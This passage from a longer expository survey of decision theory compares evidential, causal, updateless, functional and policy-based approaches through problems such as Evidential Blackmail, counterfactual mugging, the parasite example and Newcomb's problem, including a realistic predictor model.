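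Soares and Fallenstein's *Evidential Blackmail* problem shows how expensive this can be. An artificial agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4 percent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, learns whether there is a scandal and sends a message demanding $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains this rule. Given the message, paying implies no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing implies a scandal and a loss of $150 million. An agent that follows EDT therefore pays, so the researcher can collect the money whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6 percent of the time.

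Exploration would not correct this agent if the researcher could also foresee its random choices. Whenever it refused after receiving the message, there would be a scandal, so its experience would confirm that refusing goes with scandal. The philosopher Ellery Eells had argued that agents who know themselves well enough usually avoid choosing acts merely because they are good news. Soares and Fallenstein designed the case so that this defence does not apply.

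CDT avoids both the zero probabilities and this blackmailer. It never divides by the probability of an action, and a CDT agent refuses to pay because payment has no effect on the scandal. However, CDT needs a causal diagram in which the agent's action is a single item, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that an accurate description of a machine made of transistors would contain such an item. They also describe a second blackmailer who can exploit a CDT agent. This blackmailer has a computer virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day, and releases the virus only if the agent is almost certain to pay. After the release, paying is cheaper, so a CDT agent pays. The blackmailer would never have released the virus against an agent that was sure to refuse.

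### A deterministic policy with uncertain beliefs

Everitt and colleagues turn these ideas into a precise model of an agent that acts many times. The agent has a deterministic policy π and an *environment model* μ, a probability distribution over everything that may happen, including the agent's own actions. A hidden state *s*, such as the contents of the opaque box, can influence both the actions and the observations. The model gives a history the probability

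μ(*s*, history) = μ(*s*) × μ(*a*₁ | *s*) × μ(*e*₁ | *s*, *a*₁) × μ(*a*₂ | *s*, *a*₁, *e*₁) × …

where *a*₁ and *e*₁ are the first action and observation. The factors for the actions are the agent's beliefs about itself. Everitt and colleagues require these factors to be above zero for every action, so that the agent can condition on all of them. The model therefore disagrees with the policy, which takes one action for certain. They accept this disagreement. The world contains the agent and may alter its program, they reason, so the agent may not do what it planned. They assume that the model is still accurate in the respects that matter to the agent.

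Writing *h* for the history so far, they define three ways to predict the next observation *e*:

- *Sequential action-evidential decision theory* (SAEDT) uses μ(*e* | *h*, *a*), which treats the next action as evidence about the hidden state.
- *Sequential policy-evidential decision theory* (SPEDT) uses μ(*e* | *h*, π), which treats all the remaining actions under the policy as evidence.
- *Sequential causal decision theory* (SCDT) uses μ(*e* | *h*, do(*a*)), where "do" marks an intervention, so only the past counts as evidence.

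A policy's value is the average, over possible next observations, of the immediate payoff plus the value of continuing with the policy. Each theory selects a *time consistent* policy, meaning one that takes the best action after every history, assuming the agent follows the policy from then on. The agent lives for a fixed number of steps, because a policy for an infinite life would typically have probability zero, which would bring back the original problem. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the later actions as well makes no difference, because an intervention is not evidence, so there is no separate policy-causal theory.

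The two evidential theories disagree in an example about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent is infected with probability 0.5. Seeing the doctor lowers utility by 4 and cures any infection, while an untreated infection lowers it by 10. An agent that doesn't see the doctor always meets a kitten if healthy, but only with probability 0.2 if infected. Petting the kitten adds 1. According to the model, infected agents pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2. Under both theories, the agent should leave the kitten alone, because petting it would be evidence of infection.

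An SAEDT agent that considers staying away conditions only on that decision, which is no evidence about infection. It expects to meet no kitten with probability 0.4, in which case it is infected. If it meets a kitten and leaves it alone, the chance of infection is only 1/21. Staying away is worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3

so the agent pays 4 for the doctor. The SPEDT agent also conditions, from the start, on its plan not to pet the kitten. This lowers the probability of meeting no kitten to 10/31, and staying away is now worth

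10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) ≈ −3.5

so it does not see the doctor.

Everitt and colleagues attribute the result to the agent taking its plan as evidence of good health, but their figures depend on an action that has no consequences. The model requires an action at every step, so an agent that meets no kitten still takes a second, idle action. The calculation gives the policy's choice there a probability of 1/2, so conditioning on the policy halves the weight of the case without a kitten. Without the idle action, the probability of meeting no kitten would be 20/41 and staying away would be worth about −5.1, so the SPEDT agent would see the doctor too. This happens because the event "the agent's actions agree with the policy" covers only actions that the agent takes, so in a history without a kitten it doesn't depend on what the agent would have done if it had met one.

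SPEDT can follow a good policy only if the policy is time consistent. In another example, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. SPEDT values "look, then take only the opaque box" at $990,000, the same as one-boxing without looking. But an agent that had seen the million would take both boxes for the extra $1,000, so the plan is not time consistent. Both evidential agents therefore avoid looking. For the same reason, an SPEDT agent would pay the blackmailer in the scandal case, since after the message arrives, paying is better news than refusing.

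The causal agent does better in Newcomb's problem if it can commit to one-boxing in advance. Everitt and colleagues let it pay $300,000, before the prediction, for a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. It signs, takes one box and ends up with $700,000, whereas the evidential agents decline the contract and expect $990,000. SCDT also depends on how the modeller divides up the uncertainty. The modeller can rewrite any model with a single hidden state without changing the probability of any history. The evidential agents behave as before, but SCDT then agrees with SAEDT. Everitt and colleagues know of no general rule for choosing how to divide the uncertainty. Judging the theories by their winnings, they conclude that neither kind is the final answer, because the causal one does badly in Newcomb's problem and the evidential ones do badly with the parasite.

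### Agents that learn to predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build a learning agent on SAEDT. They don't use SPEDT because they consider it hard to formalise in their setting. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a *universe*, a probability distribution over complete histories of actions and observations, so it covers the agent as well as its surroundings. The agent averages these hypotheses, weighted by its confidence in each. The average contains a *self-model*, which predicts the agent's next action, and an environment model, which predicts the next observation given that action. The agent updates its confidence after its own actions as well as after its observations, so its actions can give it evidence about other agents that may resemble it.

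The framework allows stochastic policies, but an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value and breaks ties by a fixed rule is deterministic. Meulemans and colleagues keep the agent's conditional probabilities defined by requiring the average to give every history and action a positive probability. They call this requirement a *grain of uncertainty*. Including a single hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough to meet it.

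Meulemans and colleagues' main result on prediction needs a stronger condition, a *grain of truth*, which requires the true universe, including the agent's own policy, to have some weight in the average. The agent's predictions about itself and everything else then converge to the true probabilities. This condition is hard to meet because the policy depends on the hypotheses, so adding the policy to the hypotheses may change the policy. Meulemans and colleagues construct classes of universes that solve this problem for their agents.

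They illustrate the consequences with two identical agents that repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma and care only about the current round. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Neither agent knows that the other is a copy. If an agent's confidence that it faces a copy is *q*, cooperating is worth 2*q* − 1 more than defecting, so it cooperates once *q* exceeds one half. Suppose *q* starts at 0.1. Both agents defect, but each round in which their actions match makes the copy hypothesis more likely. After *k* rounds,

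*q* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*m*)

where *m* is the probability that a policy drawn from the agent's prior beliefs would defect *k* times in a row against a defector. Both agents start to cooperate when *m* falls below 1/9, and then cooperate forever. If policies that always defect have too much weight in the prior for *m* to fall that far, the agents never cooperate.

More generally, Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games that satisfy both conditions, such agents come arbitrarily close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best according to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.

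The zero probabilities return once the agents have learned to predict themselves. In the limit, an agent that always cooperates gives defection probability zero, so the value of defecting is again undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define it by giving mutual defection a small probability ε and mutual cooperation the rest, then letting ε shrink to zero. For every positive ε, an agent that defects can be sure that the other defects too, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating 2. If the small probability had instead gone to the case in which the agent defects alone, defecting would be worth 3, and cooperation would not be stable. The result depends on how one defines the missing value, as it did in the five-and-ten problem.

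Beliefs about untaken actions matter even more when the agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in any such environment, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. For example, an agent could take the $5 forever because it expects a disaster from taking the $10.

One of their theorems rules out some of these beliefs by assumption. It covers agents that plan a few steps ahead and use the self-model to predict what they will do afterwards. Such an agent's *shortfall* at any point is the expected reward from behaving optimally from then on, minus the expected reward from behaving as the self-model predicts. The theorem assumes the agent is *sensibly off-policy*, which means that the expected shortfall after the worst possible next action can exceed the expected shortfall after an action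 drawn from the self-model only by a factor smaller than 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, it can be at most about 11 percent larger. Under this and some further conditions, the agents' policies become nearly optimal by their own beliefs, as if they planned ahead without limit.

Meulemans and colleagues say that proving the condition for particular classes of hypotheses remains an open problem. They also show that the condition fails for *Solomonoff mixtures*, which average over all computable hypotheses and give more weight to simpler ones. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to these mixtures, which are the usual model of an ideal learner.

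### Events and arguments

These difficulties don't arise for someone looking at the five-and-ten problem from outside. Demski and Garrabrant observe that they first described the problem and then supplied an agent, and that they could just as well have supplied a different one. From outside, then, the problem is a function that takes the agent's choice as input. It returns $5 for "take the $5" and $10 for "take the $10", whichever bill the agent actually takes.

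A whole policy can also be either an event or an argument. SPEDT treats it as an event, so the policy needs a positive probability, and the answer depends on what following the policy would reveal about the agent. If the policy is instead an argument to a function F, then F(π) is the distribution of outcomes for an agent with policy π. The agent's beliefs about which policy it will follow play no part in the calculation. In the Evidential Blackmail problem, an agent that refuses to pay loses $150 million in 0.4 percent of cases, an average of $0.6 million. An agent that pays loses, on average,

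0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

so refusing is clearly the better policy, even though the message would be bad news for an agent that refuses.

Such a function can also give the winning answer in both cases that divide CDT from EDT. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the policy, so F gives the one-boxer a full box. In the simple version of the parasite problem, with a kitten and no doctor, the parasite does not respond to the policy, so F leaves the chance of infection at 0.5. This makes petting the kitten worth −4 and leaving it alone −5. But F gets both cases right only because whoever wrote it had already decided which parts of the world respond to the policy.

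Demski and Garrabrant think most of the work is in dividing the world into an agent and the rest, with a gap where the agent goes. An agent inside the world cannot simply observe the function from its actions to their outcomes, because it sees only the outcome of the action it actually takes. The infra-Bayesian treatment of predictors still starts from a function of this kind, the policy-to-observation map, which takes a deterministic policy as its input.

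## Treating the agent as one function from observations to actions

The infra-Bayesian treatment of predictors represents the agent only by a deterministic policy. It represents the world by a map, ν, which takes the agent's policy and the observations so far and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. The agent calculates how well each policy would do under this map, then carries out the best one.

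### The policy-to-observation map

Suppose the agent acts for a fixed number of steps H, with a finite set A of actions and a finite set O of observations. A policy π assigns one action to every sequence of fewer than H observations, including the empty sequence at the start. If Π is the set of these policies and O* is the set of these sequences, the map has the type

ν: Π × O* → ΔO

The standard environment had the type (A × O)* × A → ΔO. The whole policy has now taken the place of the actions.

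Neither the map nor the policy needs the actions as a separate input, because the policy and the observations determine them. In the two-turn vending machine, a rule that also took the agent's past actions as input would have five entries, one for the start and one for each of the four possible first turns, which gives 32 possible rules. But an agent whose rule presses left first never uses the entries for "right, snack" and "right, nothing". The 32 rules therefore produce only eight kinds of behaviour, which are the eight deterministic policies. Leaving out the actions assumes that the agent always does what its policy prescribes, so the policy has no instruction for an agent that meant to press left but pressed right.

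The probability of a sequence of observations under π is a product:

ν(π, start)(*o*₁) × ν(π, *o*₁)(*o*₂) × ν(π, *o*₁*o*₂)(*o*₃) × …

Here ν(π, start)(*o*₁) is the probability that the map assigns to *o*₁ at the start. A loss function rescales and reverses the payoff, giving each complete history a number from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A policy is *optimal* for ν if no other policy has a lower expected loss. An optimal policy always exists because there are finitely many policies, whereas a ratifiable policy may not exist.

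The policy is an argument of ν, not an event the agent conditions on, so the agent never divides by a probability and avoids the undefined values of the five-and-ten problem. It can compute π's expected loss even if it knows it will not follow π. The function ν also returns a distribution after observations that π makes impossible, but the product multiplies those values by zero.

A standard environment is the special case in which ν uses π only to work out the agent's actions so far and its next action. A predictor is a part of the world that uses π in some other way. For example, the attendant who stocks the vending machine looks up π(nothing), the button the agent would press after a first failure. No standard environment could describe this machine, but ν can in one line, because the attendant and the agent evaluate the same function. For policies that press left first, the probability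 of a snack under ν(π, start) is 0.8 if π(nothing) is "left" and 0.1 if it is "right". If the attendant sometimes misreads the program, ν averages the results of correct and incorrect readings.

### Keeping to a plan after losing the toss

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, ν returns $1,000,000 for "one-box" and $1,000 for "two-box", so the agent takes one box. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, each policy has the same value that EDT assigns to the corresponding act. EDT derives the 0.99 by treating the act as evidence about the prediction, whereas here it is part of the predictor's description.

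The two methods give different answers in *counterfactual mugging*, a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails.

| Policy | After heads | After tails | Average |
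|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

For both policies, ν gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, because the agent does not affect the coin. After heads, whether the agent receives $10,000 depends on π(tails), even though the agent never acts on π(tails) in that case. Paying averages 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and refusing averages $0, so "pay if asked" is the optimal policy. If losses are scaled from 0 for the $10,000 gain to 1 for the $100 loss, the average loss is 0.5 for paying and about 0.99 for refusing.

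Now suppose the coin has landed tails. The predictor explains the rules and asks for the $100. The agent knows that it has lost the toss and will never be paid. CDT and EDT both treat the toss as settled and refuse, although the reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. The agent that ranks policies looks up its action for "tails" and pays. *UDT1.01*, the first post in a series on making such agents computable, says, "Observations are for locating yourself". The agent uses what it has seen only to find the right entry in a plan that it evaluated without that information.

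The one-boxer in Newcomb's problem leaves with a million dollars, whereas the agent that pays here ends up $100 poorer and knows this when it pays. Paying is still the better policy by a wide margin. With a perfect predictor, it is better as long as the probability of heads was above about 1 percent. With a fair coin, it is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5 percent of the time.

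Soares and Fallenstein give a general reason for ranking policies. An agent that ranks policies can always imitate one that treats its observations as settled, because "do whatever looks best given what I have seen" is itself a policy. The second agent cannot always imitate the first. Ranking policies therefore cannot lower the average payoff calculated before any observation. Someone who refuses to pay can accept all of this and reply that the toss is over, so the average no longer matters.

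Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* discusses a version with stakes of $5 and $1,000,000, in which paying is worth $499,997.50 on average. One worry is that a swindler could keep tossing the coin until it lands tails and then ask for the $5. Barnett answers that this would be a different problem. The map for that problem gives tails a probability of 1 under either policy, so paying loses $5, refusing loses nothing, and the best policy is to refuse. The agent is therefore safe from the swindler only if its map accurately describes the swindler's behavior.

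Barnett recommends paying in the honest version but finds no compelling argument for it in that case alone, so he turns to the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A stranded motorist promises a passing driver a reward for a ride home, to be paid on arrival. The driver can tell whether the promise is sincere. If the motorist would treat the rescue as settled once home and see no reason to pay, the driver foresees this and drives on. The best policy is to pay on arrival. This supports sticking to a plan, but the hitchhiker pays for a rescue that happened, while the loser of the coin toss pays for a prize that was available only if the coin had landed the other way. Whether the best policy can include an irrational act is a separate dispute.

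### Three accounts of what the policy is

Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009, five months after Nesov's puzzle. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code and receives an input string X, which holds all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must choose an output string Y. Dai's proposal was the first version of *updateless decision theory* (UDT), so named because the agent chooses a plan without updating on what it has observed.

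McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the formulas for two versions. Let E be a complete record of how all the programs that matter to the agent run, and let U(E) be its utility. Then:

UDT1: value of output Y on input X = sum over E of M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

UDT1.1: value of mapping *f* = sum over E of M(*f*, E) · U(E)

Dai's *mathematical intuition*, the function M, gives the probability of E if the algorithm were to return Y on input X, or if it were to implement the mapping *f* from inputs to outputs. UDT1 chooses an output for the input it has received. UDT1.1 finds the best mapping before looking at any input and then applies it.

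The difference matters when the best action in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms labeled 1 and 2. Each chooses A or B, and both win $10 if their letters differ. Of the four mappings from labels to letters, two win. An agent that considers only its letter for label 1 cannot tell whether A or B is better without knowing its letter for label 2. If it breaks the tie alphabetically, both copies choose A and win nothing. An agent that ranks whole mappings picks a winning one. *UDT1.01* recounts that Dai had assumed separate choices would add up to the best mapping, until he found an apparent counterexample. The post compares the agent's possible situations to players in a game who all want the same thing. Such players can still get stuck at a Nash equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another combination of moves.

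UDT1.1 has the same form as the optimal policy under ν. *UDT1.01* describes the world by a map of this type and defines UDT1.1 as the search for the policy with the highest expected utility under that map.

*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, and *policy-based causal decision theory* (PCDT), which Barnett proposes, both start from the causal diagrams of CDT. In Barnett's formulation, the theories differ only in the item whose value the agent imagines setting:

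CDT: value of *a* = sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* | do(act = *a*)) · *u*(*o*)

FDT: value of *a* = sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* | do(output of the decision function = *a*)) · *u*(*o*)

PCDT: value of *a* = sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* | do(policy = "takes *a* in this problem")) · *u*(*o*)

In FDT, the decision function is a mathematical object, like addition, that many physical things can compute. If its output were different, every copy and accurate simulation of the agent would act differently too. Barnett's formula simplifies FDT by omitting the agent's observations, which the full theory also takes as an input. Barnett regards the version of UDT that uses diagrams as FDT with whole policies in place of single outputs.

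For PCDT, the policy is a physical thing, such as a file of source code or a pattern of neurons. In Newcomb's problem, it causes both the prediction and the act. An agent using PCDT considers changing the policy, which would also change the prediction and the contents of the box, whereas an agent using CDT considers changing the act, which would leave the prediction as it was. Every influence in the diagram is an ordinary cause that runs forward in time. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already defended one-boxing by treating the decision as a common cause of the act and the prediction, and Barnett suspects that Spohn's theory is equivalent to PCDT.

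Another of Barnett's examples shows where FDT and PCDT disagree. Two students each build a robot to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the other's. In the first version, both students copy an exact decision algorithm that a professor has written on a whiteboard. In the second, the professor has written only "design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and both students happen to produce the same algorithm. FDT treats the robots as two copies of one function in both versions, so it recommends cooperating in both. PCDT also recommends cooperating in the first version, because the writing on the whiteboard is the policy of both robots. In the second version, each robot's policy begins with its own student's design. Changing one design would not change the other, so PCDT recommends defecting.

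### Where the map comes from

The two theories disagree about the robots because they use different maps from policies to outcomes for the same story. Under one map, a robot that cooperates meets a cooperator, and under the other, its opponent's choice does not depend on its own. No experiment on this single game could show which map is right, because each robot has only one policy and ν must give the outcome for every policy. The statement of Newcomb's problem supplies the predictor's rule, but an agent in the world has to get the rule from somewhere else.

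UDT takes as given the probabilities that its mathematical intuition, M, assigns for each mapping. McAllister notes that Dai does not explain precisely how M works. The formalism requires only that, for each mapping, the probabilities be non-negative and add up to 1. It therefore allows an M that assigns a high probability to predictors leaving the box empty for one-boxers, and an agent that used this M would take both boxes.

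Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts to do better. The first adds logical connections to a causal diagram, so that changing the agent's algorithm changes everything that depends on it. Someone would then have to find every copy of the algorithm, including disguised copies and copies in other programming languages. The diagram would also need connections for an opponent whose choice matches the agent's only 80 percent of the time, and for predictors who work from a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general method for drawing such diagrams.

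Their second attempt replaces the diagram with a search for proofs. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, the search tries the policies in turn, looking for a proof that "if the agent's program outputs this policy, this outcome follows". It chooses the first policy for which it finds a proof. Nobody has to mark the agent's copies in advance, because any such proof must include their effects. But the search can fail when the program always outputs "Low" and the world pays 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. The program provably never outputs "Medium", so the statement "if it outputs Medium, it gets 3" counts as true, and the search may recommend Medium even though it pays only 2.

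This failure doesn't occur when the program under examination is the search itself. If the search could prove that it would not choose some policy, it would then choose that policy, which is a contradiction. So no such proof exists, and the search picks the best policy whose outcome it can prove. This guarantee doesn't cover worlds with chance events, and it requires the search to determine whether a proof exists, which no computer can always do.

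FDT has the same problem. Barnett points out that a mathematical function has only one output for each input. If the agent's function outputs *a*, supposing that it outputs *b* leads to a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that *b* has a better outcome than *a*. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a technical problem rather than a philosophical one, because people can reason about logical claims whose truth they do not know. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that the theory still needs a rule for assigning probabilities to outcomes under such an impossible supposition.

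The map ν is defined for every function in Π, including those the agent does not compute, so the agent never has to suppose a contradiction. This makes the calculation sound, but it doesn't show which map is right. Whoever specifies the map has to say what a simulation of the agent would do under some other policy, which is the question FDT leaves open.

PCDT offers the most definite answer. A file of source code could have had different contents, so the supposition that it did is false but not contradictory. The agent can then use established methods for inferring causal diagrams from data. To settle which physical thing is the policy, Barnett chooses the earliest one that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, even if that is pseudocode on a napkin. In a deterministic universe, the initial state of the world also fixes what the agent will do, but the rule excludes it because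 it does not implement the procedure.

The recommendation can depend on what counts as part of the policy. Barnett considers a problem in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, which has the same structure as the problem of the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. If the lesion counts as part of the policy, the agent will act as though it could avoid cancer by choosing not to smoke. Barnett thinks the lesion should count as an outside influence but admits that where to draw the line in general "appears worryingly arbitrary".

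Barnett disagrees with Soares and Fallenstein on the same question in a case where a blackmailer reads an old copy of the agent's source code to decide whether to blackmail the agent. Soares and Fallenstein argue that even a version of CDT that selects policies would pay the blackmailer, because nothing the agent decides now can affect the old copy. Barnett answers that the old code is the agent's policy, so an agent that considers refusing must also suppose that the blackmailer saw the refusal in the code and didn't blackmail the agent.

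A further choice is whether the policy should cover the agent's own past actions. In an example that Barnett owes to the philosopher Hilary Greaves, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, with a $100 discount for anyone who registered last year. The agent does not remember whether it registered. If it assigns probability *p* to having registered, joining is worth 50*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 50 dollars, so it should join only if *p* is at least one half. But the best complete plan is to register and then join, and an agent that follows this plan joins regardless of *p*. Barnett therefore treats the registration as a fact about the world and lets the policy cover only the decision to join. An agent that works with ν has to do the same, because under a deterministic policy it cannot be uncertain about its own earlier actions.

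The modeller must also decide which facts count as settled before the agent compares policies. Barnett's rule is that the agent should ignore anything it learned between when its policy originated and when it acts. In counterfactual mugging, the coin lands in that interval, so the agent pays. If the coin had landed before anyone wrote the agent's program, the rule would not require the agent to ignore the result. In Christopher Meacham's earlier theory, the agent evaluates policies using the beliefs it ought to have had before it had any evidence. Barnett objects that Meacham says little about why those beliefs should guide a choice made now.

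### How many policies there are

Even an agent that has the right map must find the best policy. With two observations and ten steps, the agent could face one situation at the start, two after one observation, four after two, and so on up to 512 at the last step, which makes 1,023 in all. With two actions available in each, there are 2 to the power 1,023 deterministic policies, a number with 308 digits. An eleventh step would roughly square it. (Π also leaves out policies that toss coins, some of which might do better.)

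A standard environment with the same actions and observations has just as many policies, but the agent doesn't have to compare them one by one. It can find the best action for each situation at the last step, use those results for the step before, and work back to the start. This method relies on an action in one situation having no effect on what happens in the others, and a predictor breaks that condition. *UDT1.01* notes that for any policy there is a world that rewards the agent if it has exactly that policy and punishes it otherwise. An agent in such a world could not know it had found the best policy until it had tried nearly all of them.

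The map ν is just as large. A table for a standard environment of this size holds 699,050 probabilities, which fit easily on any computer. A table for ν needs a probability for every combination of a policy and a situation, or 1,023 × 2^1,023 probabilities. *UDT1.01* objects that UDT1.1 therefore needs an enormous amount of data about the world, and that the problem description supplies these data without explaining how anyone learned them. The post attributes a decade of slow progress to attempts to handle all such maps at once, since no learner can do well in every world they describe.

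The paper argues that more progress will require restricting the maps that the agent considers. The predictors described here suggest one way to do this, because each consults only a single entry of the policy, such as π(nothing) or π(tails). If a designer knows which entry the predictor consults, two standard environments are enough, one for each action that the entry could contain. For the ten-step problem, the two environments together require about 1.4 million probabilities.

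## Does the best policy settle which act is rational?

A defender of two-boxing can accept the calculation that ranks policies under ν. One-boxers end up richer on average, and before the prediction it would be worth paying to become one. The two-boxer denies only that this makes one-boxing the rational act once the predictor has filled the boxes.

### The dominance argument

The case for taking both boxes has three steps:

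1. The opaque box already holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent's choice cannot change which.
2. In either case, taking both pays $1,000 more than taking one.
3. If one act pays more in every possible state of the world, and the choice does not affect the state, that act is the rational one.

The second step is arithmetic, and the first is true if "change" means "cause". The third step needs its condition about the state. Without it, a homeowner could argue that she should leave her door unlocked because this saves her trouble whether or not a burglar gets in. Her argument fails because the lock affects whether a burglar gets in. Two-boxers require only that the act have no causal effect on the state. One-boxers can also require that the state be equally probable whichever act the agent takes. The contents of the box do not meet this requirement when the predictor is good. The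 dominance argument therefore assumes the causal view of independence and cannot be used to establish it.

Nozick supported the causal view by imagining a friend who sits behind the boxes and can see into the opaque one. Whatever it contains, the friend will hope that the agent takes both boxes. The agent knows this without asking, so taking only the opaque box seems perverse.

One-boxers can reply that the friend has information the agent lacks. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) reports such a reply from the philosopher Arif Ahmed about John Pollock's version of the problem, in which the predictor bases its prediction on a gene and the agent can take a genetic test before choosing. Before the test, the agent's act is evidence of which gene it has, and so of what is in the box, but after the test the act reveals nothing new. Ahmed concludes that choosing before the test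 and choosing after it are different problems, which may have different answers.

This reply is consistent, but it has a price. Suppose the two variants of the gene are equally common, the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, and taking the test is not itself evidence of either variant. EDT values one-boxing without the test at $900,000. An agent that takes the test will take both boxes whatever it learns, which is worth $501,000 on average. It would therefore give up as much as $399,000 to avoid a free test. (Neal claims that in a medical version an EDT agent would pay to be tested. The figures here point the other way, but paying to stay ignorant is no easier to defend.)

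### Why two-boxers end up poorer

The best-known reply to two-boxers is the question "Why ain'cha rich?" Suppose 1,000 people face a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, and half of them take one box.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 one-boxers | 495 win $1,000,000 | 5 win nothing | $990,000 |
| 500 two-boxers | 5 win $1,001,000 | 495 win $1,000 | $11,000 |

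On average, one-boxers win 90 times as much as two-boxers. Yet two-boxers are $1,000 ahead among people with a full box, and also among people with an empty one. Two-boxers think the fair comparison is between people whose boxes had the same contents, because nearly all two-boxers faced an empty box and could not have won the million whatever they chose. In their view, the predictor rewarded a disposition it had detected in advance, then offered everyone another $1,000, which only the two-boxers took.

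Group averages alone cannot refute this account. In Nozick's story of the man with the uncertain father, scholars die younger on average than baseball players, but choosing baseball would not protect him from the gene. Anyone who recommends one-boxing merely because one-boxers do better should also recommend baseball. Ranking policies avoids this mistake, provided the map correctly shows what depends on the policy.

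The distinction between a disposition and a choice also has limits. If a billionaire paid people to believe that the moon is hollow, they would have a reason to acquire the belief but no evidence that it was true. Two-boxers likewise see one-boxing as profitable without being correct. But a belief can be judged by whether it is true, regardless of any payment, whereas decision theory judges an act by what the agent can expect to gain. Two-boxers therefore still have to explain why only the gains that the act causes should count. Also, as the predictor improves, fewer people have the rewarded disposition and then take both boxes. With a perfect predictor nobody does, so nobody wins the $1,001,000 that the one-boxer supposedly passed up.

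Two-boxers have a taunt of their own, which is that every one-boxer could have done better by $1,000. Ahmed's *Newcomb insurance* problem turns it against CDT. The clear box is now empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before opening the box, the agent must bet on the forecast. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

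| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |

If the predictor is right more than 75 percent of the time, a CDT agent will bet "right" when the time comes. An agent that foresees this chooses between the two plans that end in "right". But each of those pays $50 less than one of the other plans, whatever the forecast was. So an agent that applies CDT to one act at a time ends up with a plan it would reject if it applied CDT to whole plans.

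Neal answers that no realistic predictor could create this problem. A CDT agent that compared whole plans would keep changing its mind, because leaning towards one box would make it expect a forecast that favours taking both, and vice versa. Its final choice would be nearly random, so only a detailed simulation of its thoughts could predict it. If the predictor ran such a simulation, Neal argues, CDT and EDT would both recommend taking one box and betting "right". This may explain why nobody will meet the problem in practice, but it will not satisfy someone who wants a principle of rational choice to hold in every possible case.

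### A predictor that could exist

Neal, a statistician, blames the long dispute on a failure to say how the predictor works. His paper, dated August 2026, begins with the conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. The participants must be people, including careful thinkers, and some must take one box while others take both. They must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and care only about the money they win in a single round. The predictor must be as accurate for one-boxers as for two-boxers.

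The most demanding condition is that nothing participants know about themselves, including how their deliberation is going, should change the probability they give to a correct forecast once they have chosen. In Neal's example of a failure, a philosophy student was asked only whether she studies philosophy, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, so the case cannot help decide between the two theories.

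Neal's realistic predictor sorts people into categories by features such as education, height and brain volume, and uses data on how people in each category have chosen. Suppose 80 percent of people belong to a category in which 5 percent take one box, and the rest belong to a category in which 55 percent do. If the predictor always predicted the more common choice in a person's category, it would be right about 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. It can equalize these rates by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the second category and for a random 13.9 percent of the first. It is then right about 77 percent of each group, far above the 50.05 percent at which CDT and EDT start to disagree.

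Participants who don't know their category have no reason to think the forecast is better or worse for them than for others. Real people also know a lot about themselves that the predictor does not. Neal concedes that only experience could show whether an actual experiment would meet the condition, and he relies on the weaker claim that such an experiment is easy to imagine.

In problems of this kind, Neal recommends taking both boxes. He argues for this through a series of simpler cases, starting with one in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke if it does no harm. Defenders of EDT can agree, because a smoker who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and lighting a cigarette adds none. Neal therefore changes the case so that everyone has the same craving and the lesion influences which decision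 rule people follow. Smoking is now the first sign of the lesion, but it still does no harm, and Neal thinks it is still the sensible choice.

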